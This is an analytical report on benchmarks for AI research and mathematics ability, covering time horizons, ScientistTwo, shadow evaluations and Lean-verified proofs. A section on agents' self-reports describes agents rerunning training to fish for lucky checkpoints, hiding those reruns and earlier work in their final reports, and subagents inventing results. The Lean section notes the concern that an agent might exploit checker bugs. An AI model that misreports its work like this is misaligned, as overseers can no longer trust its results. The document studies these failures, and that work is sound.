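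The curve can also distort the results. METR (2026) found that it is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. If an agent fails a few two-minute tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which tends to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. For the first agent in the table, changes of that size would lower the 50% horizon from eight hours to about five and raise the 80% horizon from two hours to four.

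An eight-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

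The human times are uncertain too. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so times of two and eight hours give a task length of four hours. METR leaves out people who fail, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take longer than that.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to include the failures. The horizons rose by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because an error that stretches all the tasks by the same factor moves the trend up without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. The times for those tasks would then be too short, and the horizons of the newest models would have grown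 faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

### The November 2026 results

The longest time horizon for a public model was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues now put it at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They find that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. METR's first chart, which covered 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. Cotra, who studies this progress closely, expected in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within two months she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

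The title of the November report also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". One reason is that when an agent passes nearly every task in a set, the results show that its horizon is long but give little indication of how long. In May, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours on its previous set as unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours on that set, but Cotra reported that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

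Adding longer tasks helps, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 version of the test, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Changing the tasks can also change a model's measured horizon. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes with that version, mostly because the tasks were different. The 27-hour figure comes from another new set of tasks, which may explain part of its difference from earlier figures.

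The other difficulty is that a program can score only some kinds of work. METR's November update includes tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Similarly, Epoch AI found that the faster progress since 2024 was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train models easily.

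Real work at AI companies is messier still, and Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents succeeded at it 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Comparing this with 27 hours is somewhat unfair to the agents, because real work includes tasks that nobody could have completed as requested, and an 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one. But these differences probably explain only part of such a large gap. The 27-hour figure applies to self-contained tasks with clear goals, so it is weak evidence of how long an agent can look after a researcher's project.

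### Beating the best published result

Timing people is expensive, so many developers compare AI with the best published result instead. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) takes 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers. Each task consists of a problem, a data set and a measure of success. In one, the agent has to predict how closely related people would judge the meanings of paired sentences to be. Its score is how well its ranking of the pairs agrees with the human ranking, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The best published score was 0.854. The agent gets no starting code and has to write and train its own model within 24 hours on one chip.

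Agents beat the published record on four tasks and fell short on the other sixteen. These results understate what AI could do even in February 2026, because the tests used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini and none of the strongest then available.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) compares an agent more directly with the people who wrote a paper. It takes five prominent papers from 2025 and removes each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the older methods and the scoring program. The agent has to invent its own method, with only the older methods and their scores as a guide. *ResearchGym* then compares the agent's result with that of the paper's method, which the agent never sees.

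An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each paper's task three times. It improved on the older methods in only 1 of the 15 runs, on a problem about explaining predictions from data that change over time. That run also beat the paper's own method. On average, the agent completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks, and it gained little after about nine hours. Its typical failures were impatience, overconfidence in weak ideas, and poor management of time and parallel experiments.

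*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results for a system of the same name from Google Cloud AI Research. The system started from 107 papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences. It looks for weaknesses in the published method, tests possible remedies on part of the data, and runs the promising ones in full. It also removes parts of its new method to see which ones matter, writes a paper, and does further experiments in response to an automated reviewer. It beat the published result on 86 of the 107 problems, by 25.2% on average. Each paper took 2.5 days and cost $3,765 on average.

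The average overstates the typical result. The median gain was 7.7%, so a few very large gains pulled the average up, and both figures leave out the 21 failures. If the failures count as gains of zero, the average falls to about 20%.

Percentage gains also depend on which measure is used. A method that raises accuracy from 98% to 99% improves accuracy by about 1% but cuts errors by 50%. One of ScientistTwo's showcase results, a forecasting method, reduced the average squared error by 2.5% relative to the method it built on, but the average absolute error by less than 0.2%. An average of percentage gains across such different measures is hard to interpret, and the count of 86 wins is more reliable.

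### How far the three results can be compared

| | AIRS-Bench | ResearchGym | ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI starts with | Task and data, no code | Data and code for older methods | The published problem, method and code |
| Limits or average use | 24 hours, one chip | 12 to 24 hours, one chip, $10 to $20 for the AI model | 2.5 days, $3,765 |
| Result to beat | Best published result | Older methods, then the authors' own | The paper's own result |
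| Successes | 4 of 20 tasks | 1 of 15 runs | 86 of 107 problems |

The first two results date from February 2026 and the third from September, but they don't by themselves show a steep rise in ability, because the conditions also became easier. ScientistTwo could read the winning method before trying to improve it, and spent roughly two hundred times as much as an agent in ResearchGym. It also used newer models.

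The papers count successes differently. Counted by paper, with three tries at each, ResearchGym's result is 1 of 5, or 20%, the same as in AIRS-Bench. ScientistTwo tries many ideas on each problem and needs only one to work. Running ScientistTwo on ResearchGym's five problems, with the authors' methods removed and the same spending limit, would show how much of the difference comes from the AI.

Comparing a result with a record also requires having the right record. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent that searched for an open mathematical problem and would have claimed to have beaten a record of 215 if an audit step had not found that it had only rediscovered an already public solution.

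### Checks on ScientistTwo's results

Nam and colleagues audited 49 of the generated papers for four kinds of fault. They reproduced all the reported scores by rerunning the code, no solution broke the rules of its task, none of the 1,814 references was invented, and every paper described its code correctly. The system needed extra correction steps to achieve these results. Without them, one of 50 solutions broke the rules, 19 references were invented, and 11 papers did not match their code.

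This is good evidence against fabricated results, a common problem with such systems, but weaker evidence that the gains are real improvements. ScientistTwo keeps testing and adjusting ideas on the full benchmark until some beat the published score, then chooses the best. When many methods are about equally good, one will usually come out ahead by luck on a particular data set, and rerunning the same code on the same data would reproduce the lucky score exactly. New data would be a better test. ScientistTwo's forecasting method reportedly worked on unfamiliar data sets, but that is a single case.

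The papers also read well. An automated reviewer that had played no part in developing them gave them an average of 5.7 out of 10, compared with 5.5 for a group of human papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference and 6.1 for human papers chosen as spotlights at another conference, ICML. Nine human reviewers compared 33 of the AI's papers with accepted human papers and rated them about equal overall. They slightly preferred the humans' methods and the AI's choice of experiments.

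### From a better score to a better scientist

Suppose a scientist notices that a kind of forecast keeps failing in the same way. She spends a year building a data set and a measure that expose the fault, tries the obvious remedies, and publishes a new method that scores 70. An agent reads her paper, takes her code and reaches 75 in two days. The agent's method may well be useful, but the agent relied on her to find the problem and to work out how to tell whether anyone had solved it.

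A graduate student with the same paper and code might also have reached 75. Machine learning advances largely through people improving on last year's results, so a new record doesn't show that its holder is a better scientist than the previous one. To compare ScientistTwo with human scientists, someone would have to give human teams the same papers, code and budget and see how often they beat the published result. RE-Bench used this kind of design, which makes its results much easier to interpret.

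Published scores are also easy to beat, because researchers often stop improving a method once its results are good enough to publish. Nam and colleagues examined the changes that a rival system, AutoSOTA, made to the methods in five recent papers. Each change altered at most a few lines of settings and added no new component to the method. On the four of these papers that ScientistTwo also improved, AutoSOTA's median gain was 5.0%, compared with 2.2% for ScientistTwo.

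However, ScientistTwo can also improve on its own results. On one problem, finding a faster way to split text into the units that language models read, it beat the human method by 10.9%. Starting from that result, it gained another 9.6%, and then 8.2% in a third round. In the last two rounds it was improving on work that no person had done, although people had chosen the problem and the measure.

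Choosing the measure is a substantial part of the work. Another of ScientistTwo's methods, which makes a language model forget selected information, raised the overall score from 0.705 to 0.916. But one of the separate measures, where lower is better, worsened considerably, from 0.004 to 0.071. Whether that is acceptable depends on why someone wants the model to forget, and a researcher who cared most about that measure would keep the human method.

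The single success in ResearchGym supports a stronger conclusion than most of ScientistTwo's 86, because the agent did not have the human researchers' method to build on. It found a better method than theirs for a problem they had already defined, which is part of a scientist's job. One run is too few to show how often an AI can do this, and the test used models that are now well behind the best.

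The tasks come from a narrow part of research. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers and removed those that were mainly theory or analysis, lacked public code or data, or needed too much computing power. That left 90, from which they chose five by hand, partly because a program could score the result. An AI that beat the published results of all five papers would show that it can improve methods in small experiments with a clear score, but most of the 1,387 papers would be outside the test.

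## Open-ended research projects: choosing the method and finding a new idea

On a task with a scoring program, an agent finds out within minutes or hours whether an idea worked. It changes the code, runs the program and keeps the change if the score goes up. Researchers call this hill-climbing, and an agent can do it well even if most of its ideas are poor.

*Open-ended research* offers no such feedback. Suppose a team wants to know why a language model's answers get worse in long conversations. The cause might be the model's design, its training data or the test, and no program can score an explanation. The team has to decide which cause to investigate first and what evidence would settle the question. If a small experiment finds nothing, the idea may be wrong or the experiment may have been too small. An agent that hill-climbed on this problem might raise the model's accuracy in long conversations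 without finding out why it had been low.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect agents to make quick progress on measurable goals, such as making AI systems more efficient, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress in AI research as a whole. The effect on AI research depends largely on how many research questions a company can turn into scored tasks. Lowering a model's pretraining loss is one such task, and agents could work on it day and night.

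### Taking the guidance away

*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an agent depends on instructions by giving it the same project several times, with less help each time. It includes 60 projects from 11 fields, including astronomy, chemistry, medicine and robotics. Each project's data, required output and scoring stay the same at every level of help.

In one project, the data record how a physical system changes across a surface over time, and the agent has to predict its behaviour. At level B1, the agent receives the equation that governs the system and a full procedure for solving it. At B2, it receives only the class of equation and suitable numerical approaches. At B3, it has just the data and the goal, so it also has to work out the equation. B4 adds information that looks relevant but isn't.

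| Level | Guidance | What the agent has to do | Average score of 18 agent configurations | Score of the best configuration at B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Method and full procedure | Carry out the procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 |
| B2 | Method only | Turn the method into a procedure | 29.10 | 49.57 |
| B3 | None | Choose the method as well | 26.62 | 51.60 |
| B4 | None, plus distractions | Ignore the distractions | 26.99 | 50.41 |

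The average agent's score drops by nearly 22 points when it loses the procedure, and by only another 2.5 when it also loses the name of the method. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a method into a working procedure, and that choosing the method matters much less.

Choosing the method is probably harder than the 2.5 points suggest, because an agent that can't carry out a method gains little from knowing its name. The name may even do harm if it commits the agent to an approach it handles badly when another would have worked. Token use fits this explanation. Agents used the most tokens when they knew the method but not the steps, averaging 6.9 million per project at B2, compared with 4.4 million at B1 and about 5.4 million at B3.

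An agent could also score 100 on B3 without having a new idea. Every project has a reference solution, so a suitable method already exists and the agent only has to recognise it. This is a real research skill, like picking the right statistical test for a data set.

Agents' scores varied widely around the average. The best configuration at B3 was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, which did about as well when it chose its own method as when it followed a named one. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 29.3 at B3. Sol scored 40.9 at the same reasoning setting as GPT-5.5, a gain of almost 12 points, compared with a gain of only about 5 at B1. The newer model therefore improved most where it had the least guidance, though one pair of models is weak evidence of a trend.

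The software that runs a model also affects its score. The model MiMo V2.5 Pro averaged 16 points across the four levels with one agent program and 23 with another. A low score on a long project may therefore partly reflect the software rather than the model.

### Searching for a method that people had already found

Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closer to testing invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new technique for post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and no internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, write the code, run and analyse the experiments, and decide when to stop.

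Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, but neither model had seen the paper. Each agent's result is its gain over a strong older technique, as a share of SDPO's gain.

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the older technique, but it made training much slower. The figure dropped to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that fell within the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

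Newer models that came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up still failed to match SDPO, even though their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also fell short in a separate run in which Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

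These later runs change how to read the main result. If an agent that knows the answer can't reproduce the gain, an agent without the answer may have had a good idea and failed to make it work. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks, which agrees with the large drop between B1 and B2 in ASI-Bench.

### Shadow evaluations

A discovery can't be hidden from a model that has already trained on it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using unpublished papers. In a *shadow evaluation*, an agent works on the central question of such a paper without seeing its methods or findings. The researchers who wrote the original paper then grade the agent's own paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

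The team used two papers under review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. One is about whether researchers can split a language model's "persona", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by altering the model's weights. The other is about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that detects when new data make TabPFN less accurate, using something specific to TabPFN.

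For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, further credit for chips, and access to the open web. It could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished document. On a scale from 1 to 6, the human authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the trial, 9 of 11 collaborators expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but people had to fix only one software bug. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas.

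The trouble began when the agents tested those hypotheses. The logs show five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a good paper needs, and relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats or narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
- They rarely went back and started again. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. It then spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that no such alarm could work.
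- They managed time and money badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

These failures are connected. The agents began with their most ambitious idea, ran a test too weak to support or refute it, and moved on to something safer. After several rounds of this, only the least interesting idea was left. Better backtracking would not have helped much without better experiments, because an agent that kept restarting could have made the same mistake each time.

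Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. Sol spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, most of it on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It did find real data to test its alarm on, which was a clear improvement, but it made no new contribution. Agents built on older models, tested in *InnovatorBench* and by Garikaparthi and colleagues, were also impatient and poor at managing resources.

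### What agents report about their own results

Both agents in Epoch AI's main test reported inflated results. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs to take advantage of random variation. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average run by about 1.5 points. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's final report didn't mention them.

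The reports also made the methods look newer and more useful than they were. They described in detail mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the agents had drawn on in their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's later report similarly did not mention SDPO, which its method relied on, even though the model had searched the starting code for that name. Epoch AI could not tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

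Kirgis and colleagues found nothing comparable in their logs. Their agents started with more marketable claims, dropped them when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. Subagents, the extra copies that do smaller jobs for the main agent, invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five cases.

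The difference may come from the set-up. Epoch AI gave its agents a number to beat, so a lucky run brought them closer to the goal. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy a reviewer, and an AI reviewer kept rejecting their drafts, so one inflated number would have helped them less. But the two teams used different models and only a few runs, so this explanation needs testing. Epoch AI could repeat its task with reviewers instead of a target score.

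An agent that reports its data honestly can still draw a misleading conclusion. The TabPFN agent reported its failed experiments accurately, then claimed that nothing inside such a model could help with the alarm. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Some of the collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early was rather like gaming the task. The task may have encouraged this, because the agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report that they had failed.

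In either case a person has to check the work, which reduces the time the agent saves. If an agent does a month's work overnight but an expert needs two weeks to discover that the method does nothing, the team has lost two weeks.

### One discovery and two papers

There are very few cases. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had given a median chance of 30% that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance. An agent that could produce an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions would still fail on both of two questions 49% of the time, so the two rejections are only weak evidence against that estimate. InnovationEval has only one target, SDPO, and an agent that did badly on it might do better on a different kind of problem.

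The logs are stronger evidence than the count. They show an agent abandoning good ideas after weak tests in project after project, which would be worrying even if one of the papers had narrowly passed. But people had to interpret the logs, and the collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or the ability to give up an early belief. The core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

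The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. This probably made little difference, because the agents' AI reviewers, which did not have the authors' papers, raised many of the same objections, such as that the traits in the personas study were hand-picked.

A more serious gap is the lack of human baselines. SDPO succeeded, but nobody counts the human teams that spent 3,000 GPU-hours on post-training and found nothing. The researchers on the two NeurIPS papers had months rather than six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that their agents left money unspent and that those researchers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. That is a good answer to the complaint that the budget was too small, but finding out how often a capable researcher would succeed under the same conditions would require several human teams to try.

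Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues were unable to test the strongest version. If Epoch AI's copy had the same limits, its failure may be due more to those limits than to the underlying model's abilities.

### Newer models and evidence on the other side

The main models in these tests now have successors, and some of the newer evidence is more favourable to AI. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a brief prompt to find the training settings, choose the chips and run the training script. This saved researchers weeks, but the work was mostly the kind of engineering that the agents in the shadow evaluations also did well.

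Codex's reported contribution to the pretraining insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra is more direct evidence about whether AI can find new ideas. If OpenAI's researchers are right about its role, AI has already contributed to important discoveries in a field where people have been searching hard. But unlike the agents in InnovationEval, Codex worked alongside people who could discard its bad suggestions.

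In Garikaparthi and colleagues' test, one agent also beat a hidden human method on its own, in the only run that succeeded. Tests of newer models on open-ended problems have been less encouraging. *FrontierML*, from the start-up Synthetic Sciences, gives an agent 12 hours to work on an open machine learning problem and hides the final scoring rule, so the agent has to invent its own measure of progress and decide how far to trust it. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average normalised score of five models, 0.523, but that no model reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 problems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

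Long research tasks remain difficult for agents even when they are scored. *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December test from Meta and four universities with 29 tasks, ranging from pretraining a model to deploying a finished assistant. Agents reached the expert standard in only 5 of 464 attempts, though GPT-6.2 Astra closed an average of 44% of the gap between the starting point and that standard. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which set seven research competitions, the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap to the top human entrants. The tasks differ too much to calculate a rate of improvement, but in both tests agents made real progress and rarely reached an expert's level.

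### Research taste

People often call what these agents lack *research taste*. The term covers choosing experiments, judging in advance which questions and methods are worth pursuing, and noticing when one no longer is. A researcher whose ideas work one time in 20 needs, on average, 20 experiments for each success. If better taste raised the rate to one in 10, the same amount of computing would produce twice as many successes.

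ASI-Bench measures a small part of taste, choosing a known method for a problem that someone else set. InnovationEval measures taste together with engineering and luck. Since models that knew about SDPO also failed to match it, nobody can tell how much of Sol's low score came from choosing bad ideas.

The shadow evaluations get closest, because people can read the logs and see what the agents chose and why. They suggest that an agent can have some parts of taste without others. The agents started with good ideas but were poor at judging how much evidence was enough to drop an idea and which criticisms mattered. Their AI reviewers listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

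Kirgis and colleagues think that reviewers like these might be used to train better researchers, since the reviewers seemed able to recognise bad work that the agents couldn't improve. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Someone would first have to test the reviewers on good papers too. The *MLRC-Bench* results are also a reason for caution, because an AI judge's ratings of how innovative the methods were did not match how well the methods performed.

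A more direct test of taste would separate choosing experiments from running them. Suppose a laboratory has tried ten ideas, two of which worked, and has published none of the results. An agent and several researchers each read the ten proposals and pick three. Someone choosing at random would include at least one successful idea 53% of the time, so a consistently higher rate over many such lists would show taste, regardless of who wrote the code for the experiments.

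Even this test would not measure how well an agent chooses a research question. People chose the topic in every test above. For the two NeurIPS papers, researchers had already decided that personas and alarms for TabPFN were worth months of work. An agent could be excellent at picking experiments from a list and still never propose a question that anyone wanted answered.

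## Mathematics and theoretical science, where answers can be checked

In mathematics, an AI can avoid two of the difficulties that defeated agents in open-ended research. Mathematicians have published thousands of open problems, so the AI doesn't have to think of a question that people want answered. A proof is either valid or invalid, and a computer can often check which, so the AI also doesn't have to judge whether an experiment was good enough. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems, and exercises with known answers had become too easy to measure its ability.

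### How a proof checker settles correctness

A file in Lean contains definitions, a statement to prove and a proof. A small program called the *kernel* accepts each step of the proof only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from earlier theorems. It applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, an author can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and give *m* + *n* as the number whose double is their sum. The proof must then justify 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which it can do by citing a theorem in Lean's library. If the author gave *mn* instead of *m* + *n*, the proof would fail.

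The largest test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for a referee to read. Lean's users certified it as correct the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the four things they checked:

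1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained the hypothesis. People had written the formal statement earlier, in a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and experts had vetted it.
2. **The files compile.** Dozens of people compiled them without errors.
3. **The files prove that statement.** Two independent tools compared the final theorem with Mathlib's version.
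4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The third check is that the proof establishes the intended theorem. A deceptive file could change the definition of a prime number so that the theorem became trivial, and every step would still be valid. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a tool called Comparator that prevents this by requiring every definition behind the statement to match a trusted copy. It also rejects any proof that assumes an extra axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

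The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in such bugs in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless asked to, but Lean's developers responded with additional independent checkers. He wrote one that comes with its own formal proof of correctness, and a false theorem would now have to pass all the checkers.

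None of these checks shows why a theorem is true, whether it is new or whether it is important. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge had not yet shared a written paper when he announced the proof, and that he put the argument's length at more than 250,000 pages.

### Why a checker lets AI improve faster

A study from before AI could routinely write long formal proofs shows how much work a checker saves. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs in ordinary language, on 700 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. After a week it had returned 212 possible solutions (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*). A team of mathematicians then spent about two weeks narrowing these down, and specialists examined the ones that remained.

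The mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 solutions. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were valid answers to a misreading of the question, and 13 answered the question Erdős had meant, so the mathematicians judged about 15 solutions for each one that did. A proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed solutions without human help, and Aletheia could have used each rejection to try again. Companies can also train models on a proof checker's verdicts.

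A checker would have helped less with the other 63. It could have ruled out the 50 misreadings only if someone had first written the correct formal statement of each problem. Nine of the 13 good answers were already in the literature, and Lean can't detect that either.

Formal proofs also take extra work. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, its written proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). An AI that fails to produce a Lean proof may have found a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it.

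### From set questions to open problems

FrontierMath, a test from Epoch AI, began with difficult questions that had known answers. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with definite answers, so a program can check the AI's responses. The best model scored about 5% in July 2025. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 Pro later reached 31%, answering 15 of 48 questions, and that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The test can now hardly distinguish the best models, and even a perfect score would show only that AI can answer questions people have already answered.

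Epoch AI's next test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses questions that nobody has answered. An expansion in July 2026 brought it to 50 problems. Most of them require the AI to construct an object that is very hard to find but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix of order 668, for example, is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. There are 2 to the power 446,224 ways to fill the grid, but a program can check an answer by comparing only 222,778 pairs of rows.

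Mathematicians rate each problem's importance before anyone solves it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers:

- **Moderately interesting:** the problem is at least ten years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it, but no large research programme treats it as a priority.
- **Solid result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their median work were of this calibre.
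- **Major advance:** the median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution.
- **Breakthrough:** the median mathematician would want to know about it, and it could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

Rating a problem in advance makes it harder, but not impossible, to decide afterwards that it was never important. The first problem that AI solved, in March, was a conjecture about hypergraphs by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Brian had rated it moderately interesting and planned to publish the solution, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI removed the problem in July because, in hindsight, the problem fell short of the minimum for importance.

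Epoch AI has also had trouble choosing between the labels "solved by AI" and "solved by humans". In August it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which came from three people and Claude. A day earlier it had credited humans with another problem, about a group called M23, because one of the solvers had said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Several more mixed cases followed, and in September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It suggests counting these as AI solutions in any analysis that allows only two categories, so a problem first credited to humans would count as an AI solution if it were relabeled "human + AI".

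Epoch AI gives no percentage score for this test because it retires each problem once someone has solved it. A percentage would also be hard to interpret, since Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution that the checking programs could accept. The test requires answers to be objects that a program can check, which excludes most of mathematics, where the usual task is to prove a general statement.

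### How often AI solves an open problem

FrontierMath Erdős, from September, removes that restriction by requiring Lean proofs. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 open ones that he thought were difficult and important. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and repeated attempts, spending more than $220,000 in all, and the number of problems Astra had solved rose to five. It solved two of them on every attempt and the other three on only some. All 172 of its attempts at the remaining problems failed. By 29 October, 17 of the problems had been solved, with or without AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

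That release, on 6 October, contained 372 results from a model that OpenAI had not made public. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined it in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. The results cover about 9% of these, but only 63% of the results are full solutions, so full solutions cover about 6%. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

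OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This figure excludes failed attempts. If the model spent three hours on every problem it attempted, it used about 32 hours per result. Even that is very little computing for a problem that mathematicians had left open.

### A scale for autonomy and significance

Feng and colleagues wanted a way to describe such results that would not exaggerate them. They borrowed the idea of levels from the driving scale but used two separate ratings, one for how much the AI contributed and one for how much the result matters. The rating for autonomy has three levels:

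- **H, primarily human:** people supplied the core mathematics. The AI did minor work, such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs.
- **C, collaboration:** people and AI both contributed something essential.
- **A, essentially autonomous:** the AI supplied all the core mathematics. People may still pose the question, correct small inaccuracies and write the paper.

The rating for significance runs from 0 to 4:

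| Level | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or an exercise for PhD students |
| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but too slight for a professional research paper |
| 2 | Publication grade | Publishable in a reputable journal |
| 3 | Major advance | Among the best typical human results, at the standard of the top five general journals |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Of importance to a generation, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

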